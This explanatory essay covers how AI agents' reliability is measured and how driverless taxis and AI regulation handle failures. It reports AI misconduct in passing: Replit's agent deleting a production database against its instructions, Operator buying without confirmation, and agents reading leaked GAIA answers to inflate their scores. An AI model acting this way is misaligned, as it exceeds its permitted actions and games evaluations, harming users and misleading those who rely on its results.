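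AI systems have failed in several ways outside the laboratory. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database although its instructions forbade such changes. When a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, it made a $31.43 purchase without asking him to confirm. New York City's chatbot for businesses gave ten journalists differing wrong answers to the same question. A test that records only whether an agent completed its task would count a deleted database and a badly formatted answer as equal failures.

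### Four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed how engineers assess reliability in aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial process control, and found four recurring concerns.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | It approves an insurance claim on one run and denies it on the next |
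| Robustness | Does performance hold up when wording, tools or data formats change? | It understands "I want to cancel my subscription" but not "please end my plan" |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Its bug reports are right 55% of the time when it is 90% confident |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm follows? | It permanently deletes shared documents |

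Predictability here covers only the agent's own forecast, which it gives after finishing the task, when any refund has already been sent. This is narrower than a person's ability to foresee a system's failures.

These scores allow comparisons between agents on a test, but they aren't failure rates in the older engineering sense. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a failure rate requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and stated operating conditions, and that agents have none of these yet.

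### Scoring consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. If it succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs, the task's score is

$$1-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{1/4}=(2\hat p-1)^2.$$

The fraction compares the variance of the results with the largest possible variance, $1/4$, which occurs when half the runs succeed. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

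| Successes in five runs | Score |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

The preprint of February 2026 gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five runs scored the same as three. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, explains the mistake. The old formula divided the sample variance by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, and subtracted the result from one. For mixed results, this ratio is always $K/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of runs. With five runs it is 1.25, which made the score negative, so the program replaced it with 0. The version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, uses the corrected formula.

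Even the corrected score tends to be too high when an agent is run only a few times. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because sometimes four or five of the results are the same by chance.

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency. Suppose agents E and F try each of 100 tasks five times. E succeeds on the same 60 tasks every time, while F succeeds on each task three times out of five.

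| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 60 | 0 |
| Tasks completed at least once | 60 | 100 |

E is the better choice for someone who wants to leave an agent unattended, if they can work out which 60 tasks it can do. F could be more useful to a programmer who has a good automatic test for finished code and can rerun F until the code passes. Rerunning the agent doesn't work for a task such as issuing refunds, where each failed attempt may do damage.

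An agent that fails every task every time gets a consistency score of 1, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent performs well. People still have to learn an agent's error boundary, even when its consistency makes that possible.

Rabanser and colleagues also compare the actions an agent takes on different runs. Suppose an agent filling an order checks the stock, charges the card, ships the goods and emails the customer, but on another run charges the card before checking the stock. The two runs contain the same actions, so their distributional consistency is 1. For sequence consistency, the researchers count the single-step changes needed to turn one run into the other and divide by the length of the longer run. Here, two changes in four steps give a score of $1-2/4=0.5$. The order matters if something interrupts the agent halfway, because on the second run it may already have charged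 the customer for goods that are out of stock.

Resource consistency measures how steady an agent's use of resources, such as time and computing, is across repeated runs. It equals $e^{-\text{CV}}$, where CV is the standard deviation of the amount used divided by its mean, averaged over the types of resource. The tracker's scores for 15 agents run from 0.68 to 0.81, so resource use typically varied by about 21% to 39% of its mean. A company could budget for this variation over thousands of tasks, but would find it harder to promise a customer that any one task will finish on time.

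### Succeeding every time

Many users need an agent to succeed every time, and average accuracy can badly overstate the chance that it will. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of eight successes in a row is $0.9^8$, or about 43%.

Researchers call the share of tasks that an agent completes in all $k$ attempts "pass^k", and the share that it completes at least once "pass@k". An agent with a 90% chance of completing every task on each attempt has a pass^8 of 43%. If it instead always completes nine tasks in ten and never completes the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. An agent with 90% accuracy can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%, and finding out where it falls in that range requires running each task repeatedly.

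Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports repeated runs of 18 models on office tasks in realistic software. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 52% of the tasks on all five attempts. Given that result, its success rate on a single attempt could be anything from 52% to about 88%. Toloka has never published its tasks, so models can't have seen the answers, but outsiders can't check the grading.

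### Why identical runs differ

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely word, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. In practice, identical requests often get different answers even at zero.

One reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and $100+0.8$ rounds to 101. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change how the hardware groups its sums. Rabanser and colleagues also mention that the order in which the hardware schedules its calculations can vary.

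These differences are tiny, and the most likely word usually stays the same. But when two words are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. An agent may then open a different web page, find different information and take a different next step. A long task has many such near-ties, so an agent has more chances to diverge than a chatbot that gives a short answer.

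Some of the variation in the study has causes other than rounding. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so the researchers left these models on their providers' default settings. Web pages and a simulated customer's replies can also change between runs. The consistency scores therefore describe the agent together with its surroundings. That matches what a user experiences, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the variation comes from the model.

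### How the study tested agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files or doing calculations, and people typically get over 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline customer service representative who can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

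Removing the flawed tasks improved calibration in particular. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently solves the task looks overconfident. A buyer who measures reliability on his own old cases could misjudge the agent in the same way if nobody has checked the recorded answers.

**Robustness.** The researchers changed the conditions and divided the new accuracy by the original accuracy, with a maximum score of 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.9. They made three kinds of change:

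- GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each task in five ways, with the typing errors and abbreviations of a hurried user. One version of a question about the population of Paris ends "latest census pls".
- The test program made tools fail, with timeouts, server errors and garbled responses.
- It also changed data formats, for example by giving a departure time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

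A score of 1 shows that total accuracy did not fall, but the agent may now fail on different tasks. Suppose it completes tasks 1 to 60 as originally written and tasks 21 to 80 when reworded. Its score is 1, although rewording makes it fail a third of the tasks it originally completed. The compatibility score for model updates would show this loss.

To measure predictability, the researchers had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. They then calculated its calibration, its discrimination (the chance that a success has a higher rating than a failure) and a Brier score that combines the two. They used self-ratings because most customers have no other measure of confidence. Companies that sell access to their best models don't usually reveal the models' internal probabilities, and using a second model to judge each run adds cost and delay.

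**Safety.** GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a failure to check a customer's identity. Each run with a violation got a weight $w$ for its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is one minus the risk, where

$$\text{risk}=P(\text{violation})\times E[w\mid\text{violation}].$$

These weights seem much too close together. One deleted database in 100 runs gives the same risk, 0.01, as four trivial slips. Avižienis and colleagues proposed a scale on which a catastrophic failure is orders of magnitude worse than a minor one. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that averaging doesn't hide rare disasters, but the safety score is itself an average and can hide them too.

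### What improved and what didn't

The following table uses Princeton University's scores for the 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks. The correlations are calculated from those scores. With so few agents, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Runs without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
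| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

**Consistency improved little.** The least accurate agent, which completed 16.7% of its tasks, had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run (an average of 0.84) but varied more in the order they took them (0.70). Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the two scores use different measures of distance. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that a weak model that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent on it.

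The tracker's pages on individual agents, Princeton University's *GPT-5.5*, *GPT-5.2* and *Claude 3 Haiku*, give more detail on τ-bench. The paper reports five runs per task, but the figures on these pages fit three. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs (three for each of 26 tasks), and no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five for each) gives that percentage. A task with mixed results over three runs scores 1/9, so one can calculate from the published scores how many of the 26 tasks had mixed results.

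| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Always succeeded | Mixed results | Always failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |

GPT-5.2 failed in 31 runs and its successor GPT-5.5 in 16. Of these failures, 21 or 24 of GPT-5.2's but only 6 or 9 of GPT-5.5's were on tasks that the model failed every time. Each model's other failures, between 7 and 10, were on tasks it sometimes completed. They make up at most a third of GPT-5.2's failures but about half of GPT-5.5's. A user who knew which tasks each model always fails could therefore have avoided most of GPT-5.2's failures but only about half of GPT-5.5's. These are small numbers from one benchmark, but they illustrate how an agent can fail less often while its remaining failures become harder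 to guard against.

**Calibration improved, perhaps mostly because accuracy rose to match confidence that was always high.** An agent that reported 87.5% confidence on every task would have calibration scores of 0.33, 0.73 and 0.92 at the three accuracies in the table, from lowest to highest. The actual scores were 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5. If that is the reason, these models' calibration will get worse again on harder tasks. It can't be the whole explanation for every model, since Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

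Discrimination is still weak. It generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 on τ-bench, which is enough to help a reviewer decide what to check first but would still let many failures through unchecked. Rabanser and colleagues report that, for most agents on τ-bench, setting aside the least confident results was no better than setting aside results at random.

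**Rewording the task reduced accuracy more than tool faults did.** On average across the 15 agents, accuracy fell by 14% of its original level when the task was reworded, 5% when formats changed and 3% when tools had faults. Rewording had the largest effect on GAIA. An agent searching the web may misread a phrase, search in the wrong direction and never recover, while an airline agent has so few possible actions that it can misread a phrase slightly and still choose the right one.

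The test of tool faults was mild, which makes the comparison less surprising. It made 20% of calls fail at first, but according to the program outline in the paper's appendix, the test software then retried automatically up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only $0.7\times0.5\times0.3=10.5\%$ of the time, so the agent would see an error on about 2% of its calls. In a task with ten calls, it would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one error. The paraphrase test may instead have been too harsh. GPT-4o was told to keep all the information when rewriting, but the paper describes no check that it did, so some failures may come from a faulty rewrite.

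**Newer agents broke fewer rules.** On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in 5 of 78 runs and GPT-5.2 in 4, compared with 50 for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity weight of 0.6, so at least one was of high severity, since medium violations have a weight of 0.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. An airline that handles 10,000 requests a day would have hundreds of violations a day at GPT-5.5's rate, so the agent still isn't safe to run unsupervised.

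### Does capability bring reliability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability produced only small improvements in reliability. However, more accurate agents had higher overall reliability scores, with a correlation of 0.92. The least accurate agent scored 0.69, while the top-ranked one, which completed 74.6% of its tasks, scored 0.87.

The components of the score further support the conclusion. Princeton University's *Methodology* defines overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and uses the Brier score for predictability. Between those two agents, predictability rose by 0.41, consistency by 0.10, and robustness, which includes tolerance of rewording, by 0.02. More than three-quarters of the gain therefore came from predictability, which improves when an overconfident agent's accuracy rises closer to its confidence.

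The gains also depend on the task. According to Princeton University's page *Agent*, GPT-5.5 had a consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA. The researchers found that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability guarantees reliability only at perfect accuracy. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report 100% confidence. Today's agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests, so reliability still needs to be measured separately.

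The reply is right about safety, because an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time can still do something disastrous in the remaining runs. Its argument about consistency is weaker, because capability does bring consistency on routine tasks that an agent almost always completes. An agent with accuracy $a$ can't have an outcome consistency below $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0.04 at 60%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. This lower bound also means that the score isn't fully independent of accuracy, although the researchers intended it to be.

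Others might object that reliability isn't always desirable. A tool for brainstorming should give different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several routes may get past obstacles that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can weight the dimensions differently or leave some out. This is sensible, but it lets a seller choose weights that favor its product, so buyers should ask for the score on each dimension.

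How reliable an agent must be depends on who acts on its results. The researchers argue that an agent with 90% accuracy and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but is unacceptable working on its own. Review may be a weaker safeguard than this implies, because the experiments on complacency found that reviewers catch fewer errors as errors become rarer.

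### How far the results reach

The two benchmarks cover a narrow sample of what people use agents for, and 26 airline tasks are very few. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A different scaffold could change the results, and they plan to test widely used ones such as Claude Code.

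While preparing the final version, the team found that some agents had been able to cheat on GAIA. A file the agents could access held the answers, and agents often went straight to websites that had copied them. Looking up an answer raises consistency as well as accuracy, because the answer is the same every time. The team removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites that host them.

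The newest model in the study is Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, and Princeton University had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. It is therefore unknown whether later models are more consistent from run to run, and higher accuracy wouldn't show whether they are.

### Noticing and undoing failures

An agent's failure does less harm if someone notices it quickly and can reverse it, but none of the four dimensions directly measures whether people can do this. Pan and colleagues add two more dimensions in their September 2026 review. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Governability is whether they can audit and constrain the agent's decisions over time, for example by tracing where a stored piece of information came from and deleting it.

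Recoverability can be measured by the average time it takes to detect a failure and the average time it takes to repair it. In a hypothetical example, one agent corrupts a customer's record once in 1,000 tasks, but staff take a week to notice and two hours to repair it. Another agent does so ten times in 1,000 tasks, but an automatic check takes one minute to catch each error and five more to restore the old record. Over 1,000 tasks, customers' records are wrong for a total of 170 hours with the first agent and one hour with the second. These measures don't work for failures that no one can reverse, such as sending an email that contains a customer's medical details.

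Pan and colleagues also want a stricter count of repeated successes, in which an agent should pass only if every run leaves the stored data correct and has no side effects. An agent that books the right flight but cancels someone else's would fail. They also warn against multiplying the success rates of agents that work together. If two agents each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both would fail together 1% of the time. But two agents built on the same model may fail on the same tasks, which would make one a poor check on the other.

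Finally, they count handing a task to a person as reliable behaviour when the agent recognises that its reasoning is incomplete. A test that records only completed tasks gives no credit for this, so it rewards guessing. But if handovers count as reliable, an agent that hands over every task would have a perfect record, so a buyer also needs to know what share of tasks it completes by itself.

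## Driverless taxis that stop when they are in doubt

Counting a handover as reliable behaviour assumes that someone is free to take the task. This assumption matters for driverless taxis, which usually stop and request help from a remote worker when their software is uncertain. When a third of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, hundreds of one company's taxis were driving in the city, and some held up traffic while they were stopped waiting for an answer. In October 2023, another company's taxi hit a woman and stopped, then moved off to park while she was still underneath it.

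### Operating conditions and fallback states

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers built it for, such as particular streets, speeds and kinds of weather. When the car can't continue because it has left those conditions or something has gone wrong, it has to reach a minimal risk condition. This is usually defined as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition comes from J3016, the vocabulary of automated driving published by the engineering body SAE International.

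Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk in a "minimal risk condition" need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that J3016, the standard that defines the term, explicitly excludes safety from its scope. A car stopped in the middle of a junction might therefore meet the definition as well as one parked at the kerb. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the definition. He would hesitate to assign "level 4", the level at which a car provides its own fallback, to a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Level 3, at which the car depends on a person, would arguably suit it better.

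### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go and stayed where it was until someone answered. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

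In January 2026, Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides. The city replied in February with the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines the two.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 PM | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car in the way and has to move it |
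| 3:00 PM | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own depots are losing power |
| 5:00 PM | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 PM | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 PM | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

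Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 PM, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the remaining 60 or so, someone had to fetch it. Some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. The length of the stops would be much more informative than their number, but Waymo treats it as confidential. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo at first refused to disclose even the number, claiming it was a trade secret.

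The city's evidence is also patchy, because its staff were too busy to keep records about taxis. The city found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven mentioned Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response.

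Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. This seems right, because Waymo had designed each car to handle a dark signal, by crossing or by requesting help, but hadn't prepared for a large part of the fleet requesting help at once. In January Waymo called the event a "novel challenge", although Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, had already pointed out in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that "California loses power all the time".

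### How the requests piled up

Neither filing gives the number of requests, but a simple queue shows how the delay could have built up. Suppose 10 remote workers each take 30 seconds to clear a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. If 800 cars each need help about once every two hours, about 7 requests arrive per minute, and most cars get an answer almost at once. As long as the cars need help independently of each other, more than 20 requests will arrive in the same minute only about once every three months.

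In a blackout the cars' difficulties have a common cause. If each car now asks about once every 13 minutes, 60 requests arrive per minute, and 40 of them join the backlog. With $\lambda$ requests arriving per minute and $\mu$ cleared, the backlog after $t$ minutes and the wait for a new request are

$$B(t)=(\lambda-\mu)\,t,\qquad W(t)=\frac{B(t)}{\mu}.$$

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
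|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 400 | 20 minutes |

A real backlog would grow more slowly as it got longer, because a waiting car sends no new requests, and it could never exceed the number of cars. But it also outlasts the surge. If requests fall back to 7 a minute after the first ten minutes, the staff shorten the backlog by only 13 requests a minute and need another half hour to clear it. This may be one reason reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Another is that Waymo let passengers finish their trips, so cars stayed on the road.

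Doubling the staff to 20 would only halve the rate at which the backlog grows. Keeping up would take 30 workers, who would be busy about a ninth of the time on a normal day. The company could instead have the cars send fewer requests. Cutting three in four would leave 15 per minute, which the original ten workers could handle.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. That ratio may be ample when cars need help at different times, but it is little help in predicting how the cars would fare in a disaster.

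The order in which staff answer the cars' requests also matters. Smith noticed that some of the stopped Waymo cars were blocking others. Answering a car at the back of such a line achieves nothing until the car at the front has moved, so staff who take requests in order of arrival waste some of their time. Smith suggests managing the fleet as one system instead of treating each car separately. He also raises the worse possibility that a power cut could take down the mobile network. Any car that needed an answer would then have to wait until the network came back, however many staff were available.

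### What changed afterwards

To address the problem early, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way for staff to mark a whole region as blacked out. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that a Waymo manager told the city's supervisors in March that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals.

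This should prevent another such backlog, but it removes a safety check that Waymo had added. If one unconfirmed crossing in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), 7,000 such crossings would include about seven dangerous ones. The 7,000 successful crossings in December are only partial evidence that the cars can manage alone, because remote staff had confirmed some of them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules in April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an emergency zone, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The rules also set standards for remote staff, require companies to report immobilised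 cars, and let the DMV limit the size of a fleet or the weather it drives in. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* gives 1 July as the date the emergency provisions take effect.

An order to leave helps only if the cars can move. On the evening of the power cut, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 PM telling companies to avoid the area around a fire, but a Waymo car still blocked Grant Avenue. The 30-second rule better fits what went wrong, although a tow truck may still be slow to arrive after a hotline worker answers promptly.

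Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, the fleet failed in another way when cars ran out of charge while idling in Fourth of July traffic and blocked the road for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). Waiting drains the battery, so even a stopped car can't wait indefinitely. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

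In August, regulators nevertheless let Waymo expand across 18 counties. *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a Waymo spokesperson's estimate that, based on miles driven, the company's cars have 94% fewer collisions causing serious injury. Even if the estimate is accurate, a collision count doesn't include harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. San Francisco had asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, which is sensible because a single problem can stop 3,000 cars as easily as 800, while the number of tow trucks and firefighters stays the same.

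### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a San Francisco crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Koopman's reconstruction from two reports that Cruise commissioned, the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

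The pullover was a fallback meant to make the situation safer by taking the car out of traffic. The alternative, an emergency stop, would have kept the car where it was. According to Carrier Management (2024), the engineering consultancy Exponent traced the choice to software errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. The software classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over after a minor bump from the side clears the lane and does little harm, but it was a terrible choice with a person under the car.

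The car had evidence that could have corrected the diagnosis. Its software last classified the woman correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. She was then so close that the car's body hid much of her from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the car failed without any broken part, as an image classifier does when it confidently labels something outside its training data.

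A much cruder check ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, a wheel began to spin, and the slip triggered a degraded mode that stopped the car. Without this check, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. The check worked because the software didn't need to identify the cause to detect that the car wasn't moving as it should.

Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. He also suggests, without direct evidence, that Cruise's designers may have favoured pulling over because earlier Cruise cars had been fiercely criticised for blocking streets. If so, the pressure to avoid blocking streets contributed to a more serious failure.

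The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November and later shut down. According to Koopman, this lack of candour was arguably the main reason for the shutdown, more than the crash itself.

### Stopping or moving

The outage and the collision seem to teach opposite lessons, since the Waymo cars stayed still for too long and the Cruise car should not have moved. A simple cost rule accounts for both. Let $p$ be the chance that moving will injure someone and $H$ the harm if it does. Let $b$ be the harm done by blocking the road for a minute, and $w$ the number of minutes until help arrives. Moving without waiting is the better choice only if

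$$pH < bw,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<\frac{bw}{H}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injury is 10,000 times as bad as a minute's obstruction. If help is a minute away, the car should move only when the chance of injury is below 1 in 10,000. After the Cruise car hit something that its software treated as possibly a person, there was no basis for putting the risk that low. If help is 20 minutes away, the limit rises to 1 in 500, and the risk for a car that has come to a dark but quiet junction might well be below that.

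When the queue for remote help is long, a car can reasonably take risks that it should leave to a person when staff are free. Designers therefore need to know how quickly someone will answer on the worst day before they choose a fallback. The harm from blocking the road also varies widely. A stopped car may inconvenience nobody at 3 AM but hold up an ambulance at 5 PM, and the car's software may not have the information to distinguish the two cases.

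The rule also depends on a good estimate of $p$, which the Cruise software lacked. To make the fallback depend less on the diagnosis, the car could stay still after any impact until the software or a remote worker has accounted for everyone who was near it. This would sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump, which is a minor drawback if a remote worker answers within a minute.

### Conditions that the software doesn't register

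None of these fallbacks helps when the software is wrong but not in doubt. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars after some failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. After these corrections, three cars entered a closed section of a California freeway, so the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, effective 11 November.

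Excluding construction zones from a car's operational design domain achieves nothing if the car can't recognise one. The car can avoid freeways because they are on the map. The ban rules out many journeys that would have been safe, but excluding too much does less harm than missing some construction zones. The same reasoning applies to the user who checks 300 documents to be sure of covering 100 handwritten ones.

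Three cars entering the same closure also show a risk specific to fleets. If one human driver misreads a sign, the next may well read it correctly, but cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake. A company should therefore treat the first such mistake by one of its cars as a warning about all of them.

### What other people on the road can foresee

Drivers at a four-way stop rely on one another to take turns. A car that reaches the front and stays there breaks the pattern, and the drivers behind can't tell whether it will go in five seconds or in half an hour. Many of the stopped Waymo cars had their hazard lights flashing, which warned people that something was wrong but didn't show what the cars would do next. California's new rules require a visual indicator that the automated system is engaged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty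 Deployment* (2026), but the indicator doesn't help other drivers predict when the car will move.

Firefighters also don't know beforehand which method will get a stopped car to move, and they have less time to find out. According to SFMTA's filing, they first try to direct the car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external microphone, and finally ask the company to release control so that they can drive the car away themselves.

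Making a car more predictable can make its response less suited to the situation. An ambulance driver could easily anticipate a car that always pulled to the right and stopped, but that car would have dragged the woman in San Francisco. A car with dozens of responses might choose better but be hard for others to predict. A reasonable compromise would be a few fallbacks, such as staying put, clearing the lane and proceeding slowly, each with its own signal. Ambulance crews could learn the signals in training, and other drivers could learn them as they learnt what hazard lights mean.

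## What law and standards require when an AI system fails

California's new rules for driverless cars include deadlines that are easy to check. For example, a company must answer a firefighter within 30 seconds. General rules on AI contain few such figures because they cover many kinds of system. They rely instead on words such as "appropriate" and "consistently", which each company has to interpret for itself.

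### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its most detailed requirements on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose such as hiring or law enforcement, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. An employer who buys the system, called a "deployer", has fewer duties.

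According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout its life. The provider's instructions must include the system's level of accuracy and how it was measured. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults within the system or its surroundings.

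To show consistent performance, a provider would have to keep measuring accuracy after release. But the tests of model updates showed that a new version can make new mistakes without becoming less accurate overall. The provider of a hiring program could then reasonably claim consistency even if recruiters no longer knew which applicants to recheck.

Article 15 doesn't require fail-safe plans. Providers "may" achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. Redundancy works well when a part breaks and a second part can take over, but it does little when a learned system misreads an unfamiliar input, since a second copy of the same model will probably misread it too.

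### When the duties begin

Article 15 was due to apply to systems in the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. Its preamble attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. It also lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the Act's requirements address, although no article requires a system's failures to be predictable.

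Many older systems will be exempt from these duties for longer. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring program before December 2027, it can go on selling identical copies without complying until it significantly changes the design. This could give the provider a reason to delay redesigning a program with a known weakness, because the redesign might bring all the duties into force at once. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

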